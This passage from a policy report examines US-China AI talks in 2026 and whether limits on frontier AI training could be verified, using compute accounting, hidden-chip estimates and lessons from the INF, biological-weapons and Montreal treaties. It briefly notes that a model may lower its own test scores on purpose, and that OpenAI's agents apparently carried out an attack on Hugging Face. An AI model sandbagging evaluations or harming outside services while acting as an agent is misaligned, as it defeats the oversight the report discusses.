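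By early December neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working. Even so, it suits governments that see AI risk differently, because a government that considers an AI catastrophe almost impossible would still want to know whether an attack on its hospitals was an accident. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, which is much easier than agreeing on how likely AI is to escape human control. However, a warning helps only after something has gone wrong.

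### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for that month's meeting by saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a step towards common tests, the third level of coordination.

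Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. No published account of the meeting appears to describe a discussion of testing. Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safety measures. When a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined them for a three-way meeting and said afterwards that all three broadly agreed that they needed to pay attention to security threats from AI.

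Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. Guardrails agreed between two governments do not conflict with his opposition to global regulation.

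The same day, Bessent described a more specific agreement in a CNBC interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are quite different rules. If a general orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the second rule but arguably breaks the first.

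Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises a similar question, whether a person could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He said that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A rule that a human must be "involved" would do little to prevent this, because a commander who approved every recommendation without thinking would still meet it.

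VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention military decisions.

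| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" (September) | Both sides agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
| Incident channel (September) | The two sides will create one | The same |
| Safety measures (November) | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination |
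| Military decisions (November) | Humans must be involved, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

The accounts match best on the incident channel, which both governments put in writing. Xi may have accepted the principle of the military agreement in conversation before officials had settled a text, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a military commitment. The public record does not show which happened. Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but it is weaker evidence of Chinese consent because only the American side has described it.

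### Chip controls, copying and trade

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules affect data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but Xi still received Trump warmly.

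Bessent said the second-tier H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, and that they had ordered few. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he conceded that China would then make its own. Neither man suggested relaxing export controls in return for cooperation on safety.

Bessent, who negotiated the incident channel, also presented staying ahead as a safety measure, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. China's Framework 3.0 lists export controls on chips among the risks of AI. Each government considers part of the other's policy a danger, which leaves little room to agree on limits. The incident channel avoids this problem because it can work without either side changing its position on chips.

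In September Americans also accused Chinese companies of copying US models. Such complaints usually concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and Amodei's plan that month called for action against it. The suspicion makes an exchange on testing harder because detailed test records contain many of a model's answers, which another developer could use as training material. American officials could describe their methods without sharing the records, but China would then have less evidence for checking the results.

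The AI talks also depend on the state of trade relations, partly because the same officials handle both. On 30 November Washington warned American companies that China could seize their assets under new regulations if they complied with US sanctions or export controls. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI dialogue could easily lapse with it, even if neither side objects to the dialogue itself.

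### Two readings of the record

The hopeful reading is that rivals can agree on narrow dangers that threaten them both. Biden and Xi did so on nuclear weapons while American chip controls were in force, and Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel while the dispute over chips continued. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable.

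Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, offers the other reading. He told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the current relationship would allow. Events since then mostly support him. Trump and Bessent announced more in November than in September, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting added nothing concrete on AI. McGuire still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

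The two readings differ mainly over what happens next. If McGuire is right, the governments may open the channel but will probably share little through it, because agreeing on a threshold and on how much to disclose would strain the relationship. If the hopeful reading is right, they should be able to settle those details and then compare how they test models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for November was to begin discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. That discussion may well have happened in private, but it would only have been an exchange of information.

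So far McGuire's reading fits the written record better. But six months is a short time to judge a process that has produced at least a small result at each stage: an agreement to talk in May, a formal dialogue and a promised channel in September, and a spoken understanding in November. The process also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A channel with its own staff and procedures would be more likely to survive a change of president.

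Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. American planners have treated the summit largely as a backdrop for the two leaders since at least July, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). A joint text on military decisions, or an agreed threshold for using the incident channel, would not require the United States to sell chips or China to stop training models. Either would be the clearest sign that McGuire had set the limit too low.

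## Whether compliance could be checked, and what earlier treaties show

Under a written agreement on military AI, each government would be unsure whether the other was complying. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. The problem would be worse for limits on AI development, because a state could gain more by breaking them.

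Verification matters most where trust is low and only some governments are frightened of AI's risks. A sceptical government has more reason to cheat than a frightened one, and in the earlier two-state example, the penalty needed to keep the sceptical state cautious grew as the chance of detection fell.

Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Checks can provide some of that confidence without changing anyone's mind about the danger. Governments may also want the same limit for different reasons, and inspectors would count the same chips whatever those reasons were. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt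 mainly because they fear AI could permanently disempower humanity, but they point out that it would also suit people who worry about mass unemployment or misuse.

### Promises that could be checked

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the most detailed survey of verification methods. Scher and Thiergart both work at MIRI, the non-profit that favours a halt. They ask how the United States and China could check on each other if both wanted an agreement but either might spend billions of dollars evading it. Ideally, checks would make a secret violation at least 100 times slower or costlier, though several weaker checks could still help when combined.

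They examine three promises: that a state has disclosed where its AI chips are, that it is not using them for a training run above an agreed size, and that the results of its model tests are genuine.

To check the first, each country could declare its data centres and let inspectors count the chips. They would compare a random sample with a registry, and cameras would show whether anyone had moved chips in or out. New advanced chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make them. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in the reply limits how far away a chip can be. But a state could fake a chip's location by extracting the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.

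Model tests are hard to check. Evaluators have to know that they are testing the model the developer actually uses, and neither side wants to reveal its secrets. A secure part of a chip could run the test and produce a digital fingerprint of the model to compare with the one in use. Scher and Thiergart consider this problem mostly solved in principle but doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. Even genuine results can understate a model's abilities, because evaluators may not know how to bring them all out, and the developer or the model itself may lower the score on purpose.

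Whistleblowers and private interviews with staff could help check compliance with all three promises. Other states could offer asylum to people who report violations. These methods need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

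The table shows which methods rely on existing technology. The times in brackets are Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long development would take.

| Promise | With existing technology | With further development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Registry, inspectors, cameras, satellite images | Chips that prove their location (2–4 years) |
| No training run above a limit | Switching chips off, reading the code, limiting connections between chips | Repeating samples of declared work (1–5 years), tamper-proof monitors beside chips (2–5 years) |
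| Test results are genuine | Inspectors watching the tests | Secure chips that confirm which model ran (1–4 years) |
| Any of these | Whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | AI systems that examine secret material and report only a verdict (1–4 years) |

These estimates date from November 2024, so part of the wait should be over, but later papers suggest that the main gaps remain. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues found that nobody had yet built or seriously tested many of the technologies. In November 2026 *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), still described methods of varying maturity that needed further research and testing.

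Inspectors with enough access can often do without new verification technology. If they may read all the code running on a chip, they do not need a tamper-proof device to report what is running. But governments would be especially reluctant to show rivals their code and model weights, so the methods available soonest are also the most intrusive.

Combining methods would make violations easier to detect. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ones: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent methods each had an even chance of catching a violation, only one violation in eight would escape all three. But a government planning a secret project would try to defeat all of them at once, so the real chance of escaping detection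 would probably be higher.

Neither country's current rules come close to this. Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see more, but only under a voluntary commitment. Both arrangements could train people to examine a frontier developer, but they wouldn't convince a rival government, which would want its own inspectors or ones it had helped to choose.

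### An example: checking one data centre

Suppose two states ban training runs of more than 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An inspector must confirm every 90 days that a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips has not done such a run. The H100 is an older AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity.

If each chip makes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, about 40% of its theoretical maximum in a common number format, a banned run would take about 290,000 chip-days. A chip-day is one chip working for one day. The data centre has 900,000 chip-days available between visits and, using all its chips, could complete a banned run in 29 days. The inspector has to show that fewer than 290,000 chip-days are unexplained, an approach that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting.

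The inspector first needs to confirm that the building contains 10,000 chips, which requires a registry, access to the machines, and cameras that keep recording between visits.

The inspector can next rule out chips that could not have taken part in a banned run. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, but a group of 128 chips can answer users' questions with hardly any contact with other groups. If the operator has divided 6,000 chips into such groups, with only slow connections between them, each group could complete only about 4% of a banned run on its own in 90 days. The inspector can confirm this arrangement by examining cables and network equipment, without reading any code. This rules out 540,000 chip-days and leaves 360,000, which is still too many.

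The operator therefore has to show what the other 4,000 chips were doing. Suppose its logs record several smaller training runs that used 200,000 chip-days in total, and the operator saved copies of each model at intervals. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the calculations in a data centre both governments trust, and compares the results with the saved copies. If they match, 160,000 chip-days remain unexplained, little more than half of what a banned run would need.

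This would clear the data centre if it were considered alone, but a second one with the same amount unexplained would bring the total to 320,000, enough for a banned run if the two could work together. The inspector therefore needs records from other sites and must carry the total over from one visit to the next, in case a run began before the previous visit.

The assumed speed also matters, because an H100 can process less precise numbers twice as fast. An operator who trained that way would need only about 145,000 chip-days, so the 160,000 left over would be enough. A careful inspector therefore has to assume the fastest plausible method. Operators could also exaggerate how much computation their declared runs required. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run of 10²⁵ calculations may really involve 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an operator could claim repetitions that never took place.

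The trusted data centre may be the hardest requirement to meet, because both governments would have to believe that it leaked nothing. Without one, the operator could split more chips into small groups or switch them off, but this would prevent some work that the treaty allows. For example, slow connections might permit text but not images or video.

### Hidden chips and cheaper training

Inspectors can examine only the sites they know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and missed a secret weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War.

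Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider hidden capacity the most likely reason that any agreement based on controlling chips would fail. They are more optimistic about monitoring known chips and tracking new ones, because few companies make the essential parts. But millions of chips are already in use. Of the 20.2 million they count worldwide, 15.7 million can be traced to an owner through public data, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

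How much this matters depends on the limit. Four of the proposals they compare set one. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, another above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷. The table combines the chip speed from the example above with their findings on how visible a site would be.

| H100s at a hidden site | How visible it is | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
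|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days | 8 years | About 790 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like a hospital's | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable if nobody disguises it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A lower limit on training compute is safer because nobody knows how large a run has to be before it becomes dangerous, but it is far harder to enforce. To enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, states would mainly have to find enormous sites, whereas a training run in an ordinary-looking building could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month.

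Scher and colleagues choose the lower limit and would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The smallest group that Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can reliably detect is about 600 times larger, so the ban would have to rely on registering chips already in use and tracking new ones from the factory.

The detection figure is uncertain. It comes from one study of satellite images, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed all the smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that disguised its site might conceal more than 10,000 chips.

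Tracking can also fail. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that by mid-November 2026 Trump had authorised action three times that year against companies suspected of illegally sending advanced Nvidia chips to China. A treaty would oblige China to declare any smuggled chips, but China could leave some undeclared, and American inspectors would not know how many to look for.

Checking compliance gets harder over time because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations. If the number needed halved every year, negotiators would have to lower a limit of 10²⁵ calculations to 10²⁴ within about three years and four months to keep covering the same abilities. In the table, that cuts the time 1,000 hidden chips would need to reach the limit from 289 days to 29. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant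 sites, which would let a cheater use many small buildings instead of one large one.

### Progress that needs little computing power

Under a limit on large training runs, developers could still make AI more capable by giving a finished model a little extra training or letting it work longer on each problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the premise that controlling only computing power would leave developers free to advance through better data and algorithms, and considers how states could check compliance with a ban on certain research.

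Checking compliance with limits on AI research would be hard but not hopeless, because few people can currently advance frontier AI and most of their ideas need a lot of computing power to test. Inspectors could interview those people and look for unexplained experiments. But if AI systems took over more of the research, there would be fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would also have to judge what scientists are working on, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

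Finally, even perfect checks would show only that a state had kept to the rule. A model trained with fewer calculations than the limit could still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat finding technical rules that would reduce the risk as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Why a limit needs conditions for ending it

A limit on computing power is a rough substitute for a limit on danger. It becomes too loose as training requires less computing power, and would be too strict if researchers learned to build powerful models safely. Finke argues that before signing, governments will want to know how the restrictions could end, because they would be giving up large benefits in the meantime.

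If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state generally cannot leave it under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A government that expects its view of AI to change may refuse to join on those terms, or may join and later cheat.

Earlier treaties offer little to copy. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental agreements and found none that set out what its members had to achieve before the whole agreement would end. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. These withdrawal clauses can cause disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but several other members do not recognise its withdrawal.

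A good condition for lifting the limits would track the real level of risk, be easy to verify, leave governments enough freedom and have worked before. None of Finke's candidates does well on all four counts. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may not be safe by then. A panel of experts could judge safety, but a government might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the panel. States could wait for a period without AI accidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

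In his own plan, the new organisation would have five years to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end.

This would give states with different fears time to negotiate, but it seems to favour the sceptics, who could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke suggests that approval by some members could be enough, but that would help only if the sceptics had agreed to it in advance. He also assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they did, the disagreement that makes an exit hard to negotiate would already be much smaller.

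### Four earlier cases

Past agreements on other dangers show how particular arrangements worked in practice. The four cases here include a clear failure and a treaty that worked for years before collapsing. They cannot give a reliable success rate, because a different selection would give a different rate, and any list of agreements leaves out those that governments never managed to conclude.

| Agreement | Did the parties share a view of the risk? | What could they check? | Who gained? | What happened? |
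|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | Partly: both feared nuclear war but blamed each other | Missiles, bases and factories | Both sides | They destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | In public | Very little | Everyone, if all complied | The Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Not fully at first | Production, trade and the air | Nearly everyone | Members phased out about 99% of the chemicals |
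| Hotline (1963) and Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | Yes, about accidental war | Whether messages arrived; how ships behaved | Both sides | Dangerous incidents became rarer |

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, but each government saw the other's missiles as the threat. The treaty benefited both by removing American missiles that could hit Soviet territory within minutes and Soviet missiles that threatened Western Europe. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, and each country stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories.

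Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile after the inspections ended, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing both the alleged violation and the missiles of China, which had never been a party to the treaty. The total ban had made checking easier, because a single missile of the banned type proved a violation. Possessing an AI chip is not illegal, so an inspector who finds one still has to establish what it was doing.

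The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to AI because much of the relevant equipment also has peaceful uses and secret work can fit into ordinary buildings. The treaty did not provide for regular inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate it, then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the authorities blamed on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

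Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet programme, said he had believed the Americans were doing the same until he visited their old weapons sites in 1991. Without inspections, the United States could not easily prove that it was keeping its promise, so its restraint did little to encourage Soviet restraint. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system. Washington rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets, two objections that AI companies could also make today.

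The Montreal Protocol shows that states can act before they fully agree about a danger. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but by 1987 they had not yet proved that chemicals called CFCs caused it, and several European governments were more doubtful than the United States. Governments still agreed that year to cut CFCs by half, and as the evidence improved they agreed to phase them out completely. Chemical companies could profit from substitutes. Poorer countries received extra time to comply and, from 1990, money, while restrictions on trade with non-members gave those countries a reason to join.

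Countries in the Montreal Protocol report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists can also measure those chemicals in the air. In 2018 researchers announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there took action. Scientists could not detect an illegal AI training run by measuring the air in this way.

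The benefits that earlier treaties used to attract members may be easier to copy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons both help members with peaceful uses of the technologies they oversee, and suggests that an AI agreement could share safe applications. That would suit the many governments that put capacity-building first. The help would have to be chosen carefully, because sharing a very capable model could itself add to the risk.

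The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement required much less. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter link, which their leaders first used in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In 1972 they agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other and would signal dangerous manoeuvres, and their navies met every year to discuss violations. Neither agreement needed inspectors. An American captain could see whether a Soviet ship was steering towards him. The rules did not settle every dispute, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

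The planned US-China incident channel most resembles these two agreements. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposes copying the format of the regular US-China talks on military safety at sea and adapting the existing defence telephone link. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart over that link. A channel for AI incidents would work only if both governments accepted that answering a call is not a concession.

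### Where AI differs

Chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, an advantage that negotiators on biological weapons never had. But the elimination of a banned model would be harder to verify than the destruction of a missile, because a developer can copy the model's weights onto a few storage devices. Inspectors could watch a company delete the model and still not know whether another copy existed.

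Private companies also build nearly all frontier models, so each government would first have to find out what its own developers were doing. The July attack on Hugging Face shows how difficult that may be. OpenAI took days to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, whereas a Soviet captain who rammed an American ship knew that he had done it.

Frontier AI also brings its developers large revenues and offers governments military advantages, whereas medium-range missiles earned nobody any money and CFCs had substitutes. States therefore have more reason to cheat, and companies have more reason to lobby for an early end to any limit.

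Speed may be the greatest difference. The INF Treaty gave the superpowers three years to destroy their missiles. In the example above, the data centre could finish a banned training run in 29 days, but the inspector would not return until day 90. Continuous monitoring would shorten the delay, but it would mean keeping foreign inspectors or their equipment at every large AI data centre. The two superpowers accepted them permanently at only one missile factory each.
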